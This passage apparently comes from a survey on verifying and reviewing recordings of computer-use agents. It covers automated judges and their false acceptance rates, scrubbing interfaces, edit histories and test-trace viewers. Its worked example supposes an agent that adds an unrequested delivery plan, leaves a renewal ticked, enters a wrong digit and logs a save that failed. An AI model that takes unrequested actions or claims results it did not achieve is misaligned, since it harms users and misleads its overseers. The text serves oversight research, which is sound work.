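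However, each system ran on a different model, and the Universal Verifier had the newest. The study also ran the older systems on GPT-5.2 and the Universal Verifier on older models. Each cell in this table for the first set gives the false acceptance rate, followed by the share of successful sessions the system wrongly rejected.

| System | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 0.45 / 0.24 | not tested | 0.10 / 0.44 |
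| WebJudge | not tested | 0.22 / 0.33 | 0.07 / 0.57 |
| Universal Verifier | 0.36 / 0.12 | 0.15 / 0.25 | 0.01 / 0.32 |

The Universal Verifier does better on both kinds of error in every column, so its design helps. But the choice of model affects false acceptance more. Moving the Universal Verifier from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cuts its false acceptance rate from 0.36 to 0.01, while the largest gap between two systems on the same model is 0.09. The older systems also improve on false acceptance with GPT-5.2, but they reject many more successful sessions.

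The experiment compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the choice of frames contributed. WebVoyager's judge doesn't receive the list of actions, and WebJudge doesn't receive the agent's answer. The Universal Verifier receives both. It also writes detailed criteria, scores them with and without the screenshots to detect invented claims, and checks for side effects. Rosset and colleagues credit its advantage to its handling of screenshots, but they also estimate that better criteria alone produced about half of the gain in agreement with people during development. A fair test of the matrix would replace it with WebJudge's single score and keep everything else the same.

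The false acceptance rate of 0.01 is probably too low to expect elsewhere, because the designers also used the first set to measure their progress while refining the system. The set is also small. The published rates imply that about 59 of its 140 sessions failed, and even a verifier that accepted none of those 59 could still wrongly accept around 5% of failed sessions in the long run. The 0.08 from the second set is a better guide, although the annotators settled those labels after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdicts.

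### Searching instead of ranking

A matrix ranks all the screenshots before the verifier has examined any of them closely. The verifier can instead look at one screenshot and use what it shows to decide where to look next.

Wan and colleagues built SeekJudge this way. It first writes a text timeline that describes, in a few lines per step, what the agent clicked and what changed. A model uses the timeline to pick a screenshot and write a specific question about it, and a second model answers from that image alone. This repeats for up to eight rounds. Removing the question-and-answer loop lowered the F1 score for whole-session verdicts from 74.9 to 72.6, and the score for finding individual wrong steps from 45.7 to 38.7. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of searching for frames, and it suggests that the search helps more in locating an error than in deciding whether the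 session succeeded.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) searches a recording forwards for evidence that the agent met each requirement and backwards for evidence that it didn't. The system makes up to three such searches, stopping after two if they agree. It counts a requirement as met only if every completed search found support, and as unmet only if separate checks refute it. Otherwise the requirement stays unknown.

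VeriCUA also separates evidence into two classes. *Attested* evidence, such as a post-action frame or the contents of a file, shows the state of the task. *Asserted* evidence, such as the agent's final message, shows only what the agent intended or claimed. A pre-action frame also counts as asserted when it is offered as proof of what the action achieved. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look but can never establish by itself that a requirement has been met.

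In the worked session, the log entry for the save command is asserted evidence. The spreadsheet frame that follows is attested evidence of what was on the screen, but not of what was in the file. VeriCUA's rules would therefore leave the failed save (E) as unknown unless it had access to the computer and could open the file.

In one phone recording, the agent's answer looked convincing, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park than the one it had chosen. Two of the three judges that Sun, Yu and colleagues used for comparison marked the session as successful. Even a judge that read the last sixteen frames, the most tested in the OSReward study, would have missed the map.

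They also tried giving a simpler judge more final frames. This improved its accuracy on OSReward's hard sessions but changed little on the full set. The result is consistent with the SeekJudge test, where extra frames did harm because the judge always had the decisive frame already and more frames could only distract it. On hard sessions, a longer run of final frames may add evidence that was missing.

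VeriCUA's advantage depends on the measure. On the hard sessions, it was right 70.4% of the time, against 57.0% for a single-call judge using the same model. But about 70% of those sessions are failures, so a judge that rejected everything would score about as well as VeriCUA. On balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on successful and failed sessions, VeriCUA leads by only 68.3% to 65.2%. On the full set it is slightly behind, at 86.3% to 88.2%. Its search also uses many tokens. On OSReward recordings, VeriCUA used about ten times as many as the three comparison judges combined.

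Some recordings don't contain the answer. On 23% of recordings from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, VeriCUA couldn't settle the question and fell back on an initial judgment based on the last five frames and the log. In a test of different inputs, it settled only 33% of cases from screenshots alone, and 75% when it also had accessibility trees, structured text descriptions of what is on a page. Overall accuracy was 80% with either set of inputs, because the fallback gave a verdict where the search had not.

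### From automated judges to human reviewers

Some of these findings apply to anyone who reviews a recording. If the selected frames leave out the map or the basket, neither a person nor a model can see it in them. The studies also show that decisive evidence sometimes appears far from the end of a recording.

These benchmark results are a poor guide to how well people would do with the selected frames. The people who labelled the sessions had the full set of screenshots, and nobody measured how their accuracy or speed changed when they saw only a few. Reading many images at once can lower a small model's accuracy, but a person who views them one at a time and can go back may not have this problem. We also don't know whether human reviewers rely on the agent's written reasoning as heavily as the OSReward judges did.

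People also make many mistakes when they have all the material. Wan and colleagues asked an independent expert to judge 278 sessions, chosen because their outcomes were hard to determine, using the same instructions, screenshots and actions that an automated judge receives. The expert matched the final labels 80.9% of the time.

The second set in the Universal Verifier study shows in more detail what people miss. Annotators first judged each session with the verifier's list of criteria but without its opinion. They then saw its verdict and reasoning and could change their minds. They reversed 16.6% of their judgements about whether the task had succeeded, and 31 of the 34 reversals went from success to failure.

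Rosset and colleagues take this as evidence that the verifier finds failures people overlook. Some annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation. The study had no group that was shown wrong explanations, which would have revealed how often that happens. The verifier does look better under the revised labels, wrongly rejecting 35% of the successful sessions, compared with 62% under the annotators' original labels.

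At least some of the reversals were real corrections. In one session, the user wanted the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set all the right filters, and an annotator passed the session because the method looked sound. The verifier later detected a cheaper car than the one the agent chose, visible in the filtered results.

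## Timelines and scrubbing

To check a finding such as the cheaper Porsche, a reviewer has to reach the moment it appeared on screen. The usual way is scrubbing, which means dragging a handle along a slider while the picture changes. Scrubbing works well on a short clip, but a long recording has far more frames than the slider has pixels.

### How a slider maps position to time

An ordinary timeline gives every second the same width. If the recording lasts *D* seconds and the slider is *W* pixels wide, the moment *t* sits at

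*x*(*t*) = *W* × *t* ÷ *D*.

The worked session lasts 2,400 seconds, so each pixel of an 800-pixel slider covers 3 seconds, or 30 frames. A reviewer dragging the slider can reach only 800 of the 24,000 frames. The delivery plan (A) takes up one pixel and the warning (D) one or two. A message that lasted one second would have a one-in-three chance of appearing in a frame the reviewer can reach.

Dragging quickly also skips most of those 800 frames. *Swifter* (Matejka, Grossman and Fitzmaurice, 2013) calculates this effect for a feature film. A player that redraws 30 times a second shows 60 frames if the user drags across the whole slider in 2 seconds. In the worked session, the same drag would show one frame for every 40 seconds of recording. The delivery plan would have a 7.5% chance of appearing, and if it did appear, it would be visible for only a thirtieth of a second. To see all 800 frames,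 the user would have to drag at a perfectly even speed for about 27 seconds.

Many players redraw less often than that. *Vega-Video* (2026), which describes a system for linking video to interactive charts, found that ordinary seeking in Firefox updated the picture only 2.2 times a second and left it an average of 104 seconds of video away from the slider's position. Jumping to the nearest frame that the file stores whole (video engineers call these keyframes too) cut the gap to 24.5 seconds. With such a lag, a reviewer who lets go of the handle when the order page appears may land at a different point in the recording.

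Even a tiny delay while scrubbing seems to slow people's searches. In *Swift* (Matejka, Grossman and Fitzmaurice, 2012), 12 people searched simple videos made of coloured squares. A search took 3.2 seconds on average with no added delay and 6.2 seconds with a 20-millisecond delay. The test design probably explains part of this difference, because with any added delay the picture changed only when the slider was still.

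### Thumbnails while dragging

Swift removes the delay by loading a tiny copy of the video in advance. The copy has 800 frames of 134 by 100 pixels and takes up about one megabyte. The player shows it while the user drags, then returns to the full-resolution video. Matejka and colleagues warn that small text is unreadable at this size. The renewal box (B) would be about 1.4 pixels across, so a reviewer could tell the shop from the spreadsheet but couldn't make out the box or the wrong digit (C).

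Swifter fills the player with a grid of thumbnails from around the slider's position, and the user can click one to jump to that point. On the worked session, an 8-by-8 grid would cover 192 seconds at a time. Even during the two-second drag, each thumbnail would stay on screen for about five redraws, or 0.16 seconds. The drawback is that each thumbnail is only 90 pixels wide.

The best size for a thumbnail grid seems to depend on how distinctive the target is. Matejka and colleagues tested eight grid sizes with eight people. Participants were fastest at finding a scene that looked like the rest of the film with about 7 or 8 thumbnails on a side, and a distinctive scene with 9 to 11. The differences between grid sizes were not statistically significant, but they suggest using fewer, larger thumbnails for recordings of software, where many screens look alike.

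Text can help people navigate a video when the images alone aren't enough. For *VideoTrail*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people about finding information in videos, and five described skimming as "blind" trial and error. One said that lectures are hard to scrub because the picture barely changes. VideoTrail divides a video into nested segments, each with a title, a summary and a frame. In a 16-person study that included a comparison with YouTube, it helped participants find key moments efficiently. However, an AI model writes the summaries, so a reviewer who navigates by them could miss something unwanted that the model left out.

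### Zooming and elastic sliders

Zooming stretches part of the recording across the whole slider. At 30 times magnification, each frame of the example session gets one pixel, but the slider covers only 80 seconds. *Interactive, dynamic video browsing with the zoomslider interface* (Hürst and Jarvers, 2005) describes a slider that lets the user skim at different levels of detail by moving the mouse up or down to change the scale.

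Zooming also makes small targets easier to hit. Fitts's law, a standard model of pointing, predicts the time needed as

*T* = *a* + *b* × log₂(distance ÷ target width + 1),

where *a* and *b* depend on the technique. The logarithm measures difficulty in bits. Reaching a one-pixel target 400 pixels away has a difficulty of 8.6 bits.

Schwab, Hao and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Pan and Zoom Timelines and Sliders*, found that the law held in an online experiment where 225 people, some of whom took part more than once, looked for a given date and time on a timeline covering 38 years. The familiar methods, pinching on phones and the scroll wheel on computers, were fastest overall. But as the targets became harder, people slowed down less when they zoomed by dragging at right angles to the timeline, which suggests that this method might be fastest with practice.

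An elastic slider controls speed instead of position. The handle follows the mouse pointer as if a rubber band joined them, and the farther ahead the pointer is, the faster the video moves. Pongnumkul, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Content-Aware Dynamic Timeline for Video Browsing*, set the speeds as follows:

- Within 0.1% of the slider's length, the video stands still.
- Between 0.1% and 1%, it plays at one-fifth of normal speed.
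- Beyond 25%, it plays fast enough to finish in 20 seconds.
- Between 1% and 25%, the speed rises steadily.

In the worked session, holding the pointer 5 pixels ahead of the handle would play the recording at two frames a second, so the reviewer could reach every frame. Holding it more than 200 pixels ahead would play the recording at 120 times normal speed.

Evenly spaced frames go by too fast to read during fast scrubbing, so above eight times normal speed the content-aware timeline plays one-second clips at double speed and jumps between them. It divides the video into shots and takes a clip from the middle of each. It then groups the clips by colour and keeps the most distinct third, repeating this to build several levels. Fast dragging shows clips from the highest levels, and slower dragging adds clips from the lower ones. Salient shots get more viewing time but no extra space on the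 slider, which looks the same as before.

At full speed, the method would show 40 seconds of the 40-minute worked session, in about 40 clips. The clips would rarely include the warning, because it barely changes the colours on screen. Matejka and colleagues point out that the method can skip entire scenes, which makes it less suitable for finding a particular scene. Pongnumkul and colleagues reported only informal feedback from users.

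### Giving each action the same width

All these sliders still arrange the recording by clock time. Wittenhagen (2015), in *Temporal Navigation in Hierarchically Structured Media*, argues that people seldom look for a moment by its time, since a viewer wants the first goal of a football match rather than minute 20. Similarly, someone reviewing an agent's recording wants the click that placed the order.

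Action-indexed scrubbing changes the axis so that each action gets the same width. Suppose there are *N* actions and action *i* starts at time *tᵢ*. Its interval runs until the next action starts, or until the recording ends. The first interval also includes any wait before the first action, so *t*₁ = 0. Then

*x*(*t*) = (*W* ÷ *N*) × [*i* − 1 + (*t* − *tᵢ*) ÷ (*tᵢ₊₁* − *tᵢ*)], for *tᵢ* ≤ *t* < *tᵢ₊₁*.

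The worked session has 160 actions, so each gets 5 pixels on the action-indexed axis. This helps most when an agent acts in bursts. Five actions in two seconds would share less than one pixel on the clock axis, but they get 25 pixels on the action-indexed one. The delivery plan is on screen between one click and the next, so its span on the timeline grows from 1 pixel to 5. Hitting a 5-pixel target from 400 pixels away has a difficulty of 6.3 bits, compared with 8.6 for a 1-pixel target.

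Long waits shrink to the same 5 pixels, so the reviewer can't see how long anything took. A page that hung for a minute looks like one that loaded immediately. If the warning appears during a 60-second wait, it takes up a third of a pixel, so there is a two-in-three chance that no slider position shows it.

The axis is also limited by the action log, which may count code that performs many clicks as a single action. A long session can also crowd the axis, and one with twice as many actions would leave 2.5 pixels for each.

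A combined axis gives every interval a minimum width, *m*, and divides the remaining space by duration:

width of interval *i* = *m* + (*W* − *N* × *m*) × (*tᵢ₊₁* − *tᵢ*) ÷ *D*.

Setting *m* to 0 gives the clock axis, and setting it to *W* ÷ *N* gives the action-indexed one. The table shows the widths in pixels for the worked session, again assuming the warning appears during a 60-second wait.

| Minimum width | Delivery plan | 60-second wait | Warning within the wait |
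|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clock axis) | 1.0 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 17 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 14 | 0.9 |
| 5 (action-indexed) | 5.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

A minimum of one pixel works well here. The delivery plan gets almost twice its original width, the warning stays above one pixel, and long waits still look long. With a minimum of two pixels, the warning could fall between two slider positions.

None of these axes helps much with the renewal box or the failed save (E). With an action-indexed view, a reviewer can even jump straight to the save command and wrongly conclude that the save worked. Lists of time-stamped steps, such as the one in the agent benchmark *Gaia2* (2026), have the same limitation.

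### Dragging objects in the picture

A reviewer can also navigate by dragging an object in the picture instead of a slider. Dragicevic, Ramos and colleagues (2008), in *Video Browsing by Direct Manipulation*, built a player that estimates how each part of the picture moves from frame to frame. When the user drags a car along its path, the video moves to the frame where the car is nearest the pointer. Karrer, Weiss and colleagues (2008), in *DRAGON*, explain that this helps because an object's speed varies, so equal movements of a slider can shift the object a long way or not at all.

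This method works better for videos of moving objects, such as billiard balls, than for recordings of computer-use agents. Wittenhagen notes that it reaches only frames in which an object moves. On a computer screen, buttons and dialog boxes usually appear in place, and an agent's cursor can jump straight to its target. The method might help a reviewer retrace a dragged file or a long scroll, but the reviewer could not use it to find the moment when a warning appeared.

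### Fast-forward

Playing the recording faster avoids the gaps that dragging leaves, as long as the player still shows enough frames. At eight times normal speed, the example session takes 5 minutes, the warning stays on screen for half a second, and the delivery plan for about 0.4 seconds.

The best playback speed depends on what the viewer needs to notice. Pongnumkul and colleagues informally observed three people and put the limit at about eight times normal speed, beyond which many videos looked like a series of random frames. *Evaluation of Fast-Forward Video Visualization* (Höferlin, Kurzhals and colleagues, 2012) compared four fast-forward displays in a study with 24 people to measure the trade-off between identifying objects and perceiving motion. Screen recordings contain long still stretches, so they may be watchable at higher speeds, but a reviewer has to read text, which takes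 longer than recognising an object such as a car.

Varying the playback speed can save time. EgoScanning, a system for fast-forwarding first-person video, cut the total time people needed to find events from 500 to 351 seconds, according to *AI-Guided Learning* (2026), a thesis on video-based learning. Removing idle time altogether is a more drastic version of this approach.

### What the experiments tested

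The main controlled studies found large savings. Times are averages per search.

| Study | People | What they looked for | Comparison | New method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift, Matejka and colleagues | 12 | A numbered clip, a change in a drawing or a film scene | 12.5 s, player without live preview | 7.0 s | Search continued until they found it |
| Swifter, Matejka and colleagues | 16 | A film scene they had just watched | 13.4–14.0 s, three other previews | 8.8 s | 4.3–6.2% errors, no significant difference |
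| Object dragging, Dragicevic and colleagues | 16 | A described moment in a short animation | 6.8 s, slider | 2.4 s | Under 1% of the clip's length off target |
| Object dragging, Karrer and colleagues | 30 | An exact moment in a billiard shot | 3.0–17.8 s, slider | 2.4–10.2 s | Search continued to within one frame |

Everyone in these studies knew what they were looking for. The Swift study excluded any search where the user would not recognise the target. In two of the studies, a search ended only when the person succeeded, so nobody could overlook the target and move on. The results apply to a reviewer looking for a known event, such as the click that placed an order, but they don't show how many unexpected errors that reviewer would notice.

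Even known targets vary in how hard they are to find. Matejka and colleagues distinguish three kinds of video: those in which a viewer can judge how far away the target is, those in which they can tell only whether they have passed it, and those that give no clue. The wrong digit is an example of the second kind because it stays in the spreadsheet once entered. The reviewer can jump to the middle, check whether the digit is there, and keep halving the remaining stretch. Ten checks are enough to find the right pixel on an 800-pixel timeline. Few participants searched this way. Many started near the middle but then dragged in one direction.

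The delivery plan and the warning give no such clue, because the screens before and after them look normal. Faster scrubbing could even make them easier to miss if the reviewer reaches the order confirmation in seconds and stops there, though none of these studies tested that.

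## Navigating software tutorials and document histories by workflow step

To use a slider, a reviewer needs some idea of when an event happened. Often the reviewer instead knows what looks wrong, such as a number in a spreadsheet. If the recording software also logs what each action changed, the reviewer can select that number and the software can find when it changed.

Most work on navigating by workflow step is for people learning software from tutorial videos or colleagues' files. Like people reviewing agent recordings, they have to find a few useful seconds in a long recording, though for a different purpose.

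### Chronicle

Grossman, Matejka and Fitzmaurice (2010), in *Chronicle*, describe a modified version of the image editor Paint.NET that records its own use. It stores:

- video of the editor's window at 10 frames a second
- a time-stamped list of events, such as clicks, saves and changes of tool or setting
- a history of changes for every small square of the image
- still images of each dialog box as it opens and closes

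The history of changes makes it possible to go from the image to the recording. Chronicle divides the image into cells of 4 by 4 pixels, so an 800-by-600 image has 30,000 cells. After every operation, it checks which pixels have changed and adds the time to the history of each affected cell. When a user selects a region *R*, Chronicle collects the times

*T*(*R*) = {*t* : some cell in *R* changed at time *t*, and the change passes the filters}.

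The filters can limit the search to certain tools, authors or periods. Chronicle shows the results as pairs of before-and-after thumbnails, and clicking a pair plays the video from 5 seconds before the change. The user can also select a button or menu to find out when the author used it.

### Grouping events into levels

A long history can contain hundreds of changes, so Chronicle shows no more than seven groups at once. It picks up to six places to divide the list:

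1. It starts with the last change before each save, because people usually save after finishing a coherent set of steps.
2. If that gives more than six places, it keeps the ones where the longest break followed the save.
3. If it gives fewer than six, it adds the changes with the longest gaps after them.

Opening a group splits it in the same way, down to single operations. With seven items per group, three levels can hold 343 operations, so they could cover the worked session's 160 actions if the groups were fairly even.

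These rules suit people better than agents. The agent in the worked session saves only once, at the end, so the divisions would depend almost entirely on gaps. A long pause may well mean that a person has finished something, but an agent is usually waiting, and that can happen halfway through a form. *Data-driven Multi-level Segmentation of Image Editing Logs* (2020) uses a trained classifier instead. It finds the smallest chunks of a Photoshop log and builds larger ones from them, at an adjustable level of detail.

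Chronicle records only one program, but the worked session also moves between a shop's website and a spreadsheet. *Graphical Histories of Information Foraging* (Waldner, Bruckner and Viola, 2014) describes a recorder for the whole desktop. It has no information about the user's task, so it starts a new segment whenever the user switches to another document or web page. Each segment's thumbnail shows the page as it looked at the end of the visit. In the worked session, the basket would get its own thumbnail with the delivery plan (A) in it, even though the agent spent only 3 seconds there.

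### What the Chronicle study found

Grossman and colleagues tested Chronicle with eight people who had at least three years of image-editing experience. After a guided tour of about half an hour, they answered five questions about an image with a history of just over two hours. One question asked for the radius of a blur around a logo, and another asked when the author had used the "add noise" effect.

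Everyone answered each question in under two minutes, and average times ranged from 22 to 54 seconds. The blur question took longest, partly because two people didn't zoom in far enough on the timeline and had trouble picking out the right marker.

Participants rated Chronicle 6.9 out of 7 for usefulness, and Autodesk later released it as a product called Screencast, according to the company's page on *Chronicle*. Nobody answered the same questions with an ordinary video player, so the study can't show how much time Chronicle saved. It also didn't test whether people learned anything from the histories.

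### Looking up the wrong digit

Grossman and colleagues suggest that other programs could log changes to the elements of their documents, which in a spreadsheet would be cells. If the spreadsheet in the worked session kept such a log, the reviewer could select the cell containing the cost and go straight to the moment the agent typed the wrong digit (C). The reviewer would still need the order confirmation to know that the digit was wrong.

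Looking at one cell also makes a small change easier to detect. If changing the digit alters 96 pixels in a cell of 80 by 20 pixels, that is 6% of the cell but less than 0.005% of the screen. Without a log, software could watch the same rectangle throughout the video, but this would fail as soon as the sheet scrolled and another cell moved into the rectangle. Chronicle avoids this problem because its cells are parts of the document, not areas of the screen.

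Which errors the reviewer finds depends on where they start. Because the save failed (E), a reviewer who opens the file finds an old value or an empty cell, which reveals the failed save but leaves no wrong digit to look up. A reviewer who starts from the last frame of the recording can find the wrong digit but may never discover that the save failed. Chronicle writes its history to disk when the user saves, so a failed save might lose the history too.

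Looking up the renewal box (B) would return no changes, so the reviewer would know the box was already ticked when the agent reached the page. But the reviewer has to think of selecting the box, and Chronicle's summaries of dialog boxes wouldn't prompt them to. The summaries highlight only what changed while a dialog was open, not options left at their defaults.

The reviewer can select the delivery plan because it is still listed in the shop account, but a shop is unlikely to provide a log of changes to its basket. The warning (D) left nothing to select.

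### Finding steps without a complete log

Several projects have tried to recover the steps of a tutorial in other ways. Their methods could help reviewers when an agent's log is missing or incomplete.

*Waken* (Banovic, Grossman and colleagues, 2012) infers clicks from the screen image alone. It learns what the cursor looks like from moments when nothing else on the screen moves. It then looks for anything that behaves like a typical button, lighting up when the cursor arrives and changing again when the user clicks.

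Waken needs a high frame rate to catch these changes. It could not identify any buttons in videos recorded at 8 or 15 frames a second, so it would probably fail on the worked session, which has 10 frames a second. It also can't detect keyboard input, so it would miss the wrong digit. Banovic and colleagues built a video player that uses the clicks Waken recovers, but they did not test whether it helped people learn.

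Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Step-by-Step Information Extraction to Enhance Existing How-to Videos*, paid online workers to find the steps in cooking, makeup and Photoshop videos:

1. Three workers watch each one-minute segment and mark every step they see. Software combines marks that are close together.
2. Three workers watch a 20-second clip around each candidate and vote for the best description, or say that it isn't a step.
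3. Three workers choose the images that best show the situation before and after the step.

MixT, a system from 2012, turns a Photoshop demonstration into a tutorial with text, images and a short video clip for each step. The command log doesn't show where a step begins, because Photoshop records a command when it takes effect, after the user has gone through the menus. MixT therefore starts each clip at the first click in the relevant menu or panel since the previous command. An earlier version that didn't use the record of mouse clicks got only 84% of the clips right.

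| System | What counted as correct | Marked steps that were correct | Real steps found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waken, 16 videos | A click on a button | 82% | 29% |
| Waken, the 4 videos at 24 frames a second | A click on a button | 88% | 66% |
| Crowd workers, 75 videos | A similar description within 10 seconds | 77% | 81% |
| MixT, 9 tutorials | A clip containing the whole step | About 92% | Not measured |

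The figures measure different things, and the crowd workers' timing was judged loosely. The steps in their videos came about 17 seconds apart, so a tolerance of 10 seconds either way covers most of a typical video. The marks that matched were off by 2.7 seconds on average. If the steps were evenly spaced, a mark placed at random would be 4.3 seconds from the nearest one on average. Real steps are less regular, and the descriptions also had to match, so the workers did better than this comparison suggests. Still, their average error was nearly as long as the time the delivery plan was visible.

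The crowd method cost $1.07 per minute of video, or about $43 for a recording as long as the worked session. Trained annotators took about three times the length of the video, so a recording that long would take them about two hours.

### Effects on learners

Kim and colleagues used ToolScape, a video player that shows step descriptions and images along the timeline, to test the value of marked steps. Trained annotators had marked the steps by hand, so the study did not test the crowd workers' output. Twelve Photoshop novices each did one design task with ToolScape and another with an ordinary player.

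Participants' confidence in their design skills rose by 1.4 points on a seven-point scale with ToolScape, compared with 0.1 with the ordinary player. Judges who didn't know which player a participant had used gave the images made with ToolScape a better average rank, 5.7 against 7.3 (lower is better). Participants did not find the tasks any easier with ToolScape.

The study behind MixT compared three formats before the automatic system existed. Twelve people followed one Photoshop tutorial in each format:

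| Format | Errors | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images | 39 | 109 |
| Video | 34 | 65 |
| Text and images with a clip for each step | 28 | 68 |

The mixed format had the fewest errors, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only four people tried the automatic tutorials, with no other format for comparison. They found the tutorials useful, but one complained of having to go back to the previous step when a clip started in the wrong place.

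### Segmenting with language models

Recent systems use a model to identify the steps. In Xie and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5.5 names the actions and groups them into sub-tasks, each with an instruction and a short plan. It processes long videos in sections, carrying a summary from each section to the next.

Their main evidence that this works is indirect. They trained a small model on the results, and its accuracy at locating items on the screen rose from 56.9% to 61.5% on one benchmark. This is weak evidence that the boundaries are accurate, because training data can be useful even if many steps begin in the wrong place.

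In *AutoCue*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how missing information in software tutorials affects learners. In their survey of 87 tutorial users, 59% said they had followed a tutorial's steps and got a different result. When the researchers watched people work through a video tutorial for the 3D-modelling program Maya, a major problem was that the video didn't show which mouse buttons and keys the presenter was using.

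AutoCue gives a language model the changes between frames, the narration and a list of operations from Maya's official documentation. The model infers the missing inputs, and the system adds them to the video as visual cues. In a study with 24 Maya users, those who had the tutorial with the added cues finished faster, and they got stuck or had to rewind less often. An expert can correct the cues and add ones the model could not infer, so the benefit may not come from the model alone.

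### From learning a procedure to judging it

People who watch a tutorial usually assume the procedure is correct and want to repeat it, while a reviewer has to find out whether it was correct.

As with the slider experiments, the results on finding a known moment should carry over to agent recordings. Of the 150 times learners paused or jumped with ToolScape, 107 were clicks on a step link. Chronicle's timeline marks the parts of the video that the user has already watched. This small feature could be even more useful to reviewers than to learners, because it lets reviewers see what they have missed.

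The measured benefits to learners don't carry over as easily to reviewers of agent recordings. Kim and colleagues chose not to count mistakes in following the tutorials, because they wanted people to explore. The MixT study did count them, but a learner who copied a wrong step correctly would have made no error. Greater confidence is a good result for a novice designer, but it is dangerous in a reviewer who hasn't become more accurate.

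Step descriptions can also hide errors. "Enter the cost in the spreadsheet" is a correct description whether or not the digit is right, and "complete the checkout" could include the unwanted renewal. The risk grows as each step covers more actions. In one makeup video, the presenter said to apply bronzer to the face and then applied it to the forehead, cheekbones and jawline. Trained annotators called this one step, while the crowd workers listed four. The longer list is repetitive for a learner, but it gives a reviewer more places to notice a mistake.

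Some edits that improve a tutorial remove evidence that a reviewer needs. Chronicle can hide actions that the author later undid, which shows more clearly how the final image was made. But if an agent shares a private file and then withdraws the link, a reviewer needs to see both actions, because someone may already have opened the file. Xie and colleagues discard sub-tasks with only one action because a model can't learn a sequence from them. This could remove a single unrequested click, such as one that adds a delivery plan.

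A model that reconstructs the steps may also make the session look more sensible than it was. *Video2GUI* (2026), another system that turns videos into training data, prompts its model to write as if it were the agent performing the task and to connect each decision with what came before. This produces a plausible reason for every action, which a reviewer could mistake for the agent's actual reasoning. AutoCue's use of official documentation carries a similar risk, because the model may fill a gap with the step the manual recommends. Neither risk matters much when the procedure is correct.

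*The Invisible Mentor* (2025) is closer to review, since it infers people's actions from screen recordings to recommend better workflows. But a workflow's efficiency doesn't determine whether its result is correct, and even an efficient one can end with a wrong digit.

After finishing a step, several learners in the MixT study played its clip to confirm that they had done it correctly or to find out what had gone wrong. They could do this because they trusted the clip. A reviewer could similarly compare an agent's recording with one of someone doing the task correctly, if one existed. In the worked session, that comparison could reveal the extra line in the basket, but it would also pick up a changed price or a different page layout.

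## Step-by-step viewers in browser testing and agent replay

A browser test is a script that operates a website as a user would and checks the site's responses against a written statement of the correct result, which reviewers of agents usually lack. Tests often run unattended on a remote server, so when one fails, a developer has to work out why from the records it left. Testing tools therefore include viewers that link a list of the script's actions to pictures of the page. Companies that build tools for agents now offer similar viewers.

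### Playwright's Trace Viewer

Playwright, a browser automation tool, can save a record of a test run, called a trace. Playwright's *Trace viewer* describes the program that opens these files. The viewer's main panel lists the script's actions in order. Each row shows how long the action took and its locator, the rule the script used to find an element on the page, such as "the button named Submit".

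Selecting a row brings up as many as three snapshots:

- *Before* shows the page when the script called the action.
- *Action* shows it at the moment of the click or keystroke, and highlights the element and the exact point of the click.
- *After* shows it after the action.

The snapshots are copies of the page's underlying structure (the document object model, or DOM) rather than images, so a developer can inspect an element as well as look at it.

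The first two snapshots can differ because Playwright scrolls the element into view and waits until it is visible, enabled and stable before clicking. The Log panel lists these checks, so a developer can see, for example, that a button took eight seconds to become clickable.

A film strip shows frames from the whole run, and hovering over a frame enlarges it. The developer can also drag across the timeline to select a time range. The action list, Console panel and Network panel then show only the actions, messages and requests from that range. In the worked session, actions come 15 seconds apart on average, so selecting the 30 seconds around the order would leave about two actions and the data the browser exchanged with the shop in that time.

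If the test fails, a red line on the timeline marks where the error occurred. The Errors panel shows the error message, and the Source panel shows the line of code where it occurred. The developer can start at the red line and work backwards.

Playwright recommends recording a trace only on the first retry of a failed test, because tracing every test slows the tests down. Another setting traces every test but keeps only the traces of tests that fail. Either policy would be a mistake for agent sessions, because sessions that failed but looked successful would have no recording.

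Cypress' *Test Replay* describes a similar viewer from another testing company. It also lists commands beside the page and lets developers inspect the page with the browser's developer tools. Cypress records changes to the page as they happen, and developers can play the test at different speeds or drag a playhead through it. The recording includes canvas elements, which Cloudflare's session replay leaves blank, but omits cookies and embedded video. Cypress recommends turning off ordinary video recording to save resources, but then there is no video to compare with the rebuilt page.

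The *Trace Player* in WebdriverIO, a testing tool, places thumbnails by clock time, so a long wait leaves a visible gap. It also marks keyboard actions with green bars and mouse actions with blue dots.

### From a row to a moment in the recording

When a reviewer clicks a row, the viewer has to turn the action's timestamp into a position in the recording. The log and the recording may use different clocks, and they rarely start at exactly the same moment. The position is

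*p* = *t* − *d* − *f* − *q*,

where *t* is the time in the log, *d* is how far the log's clock is ahead of the recorder's, *f* is the recorder's time at the first frame, and *q* is the total length of any pauses in the recording before the action.

Suppose the log for the worked session records the order at 10:20:05.0. The log's clock is 0.8 seconds ahead, the first frame was captured at 10:00:01.5, and the recording has no pauses. The order then occurs 20 minutes and 2.7 seconds into the video.

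The start time is easy to get wrong because a recorder takes a moment to begin. The recorder in *Work2Skill* counts from the first captured frame instead of from the request to record. When the actions take place on a remote Linux computer, the software first compares the two machines' clocks and won't record if they differ by more than two seconds. This limit is loose, since the basket with the delivery plan (A) is on screen for 3 seconds and a viewer that jumped two seconds late would show only the last second of it.

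*Lumine* (2025), which describes an agent for 3D game worlds, uses a simpler method to prepare gameplay recordings for training. The software trims the beginning of the video or the input log, whichever started first, so that the two start together. This corrects a difference in starting times, but not a clock that runs fast.

Long recordings can also carry clock times within the video. Steel, a company that runs browsers for agents, uses HTTP Live Streaming, which divides a video into short segments. A tag can give the date and time of a segment's first sample, according to HexDocs' *HLS.Playlist.Tag.ProgramDateTime*. To find an action, the player goes to the segment that covers the action's timestamp, then moves forward by the difference between that timestamp and the segment's start time. Because the player measures from a nearby tag, small timing errors don't accumulate over the whole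 recording.

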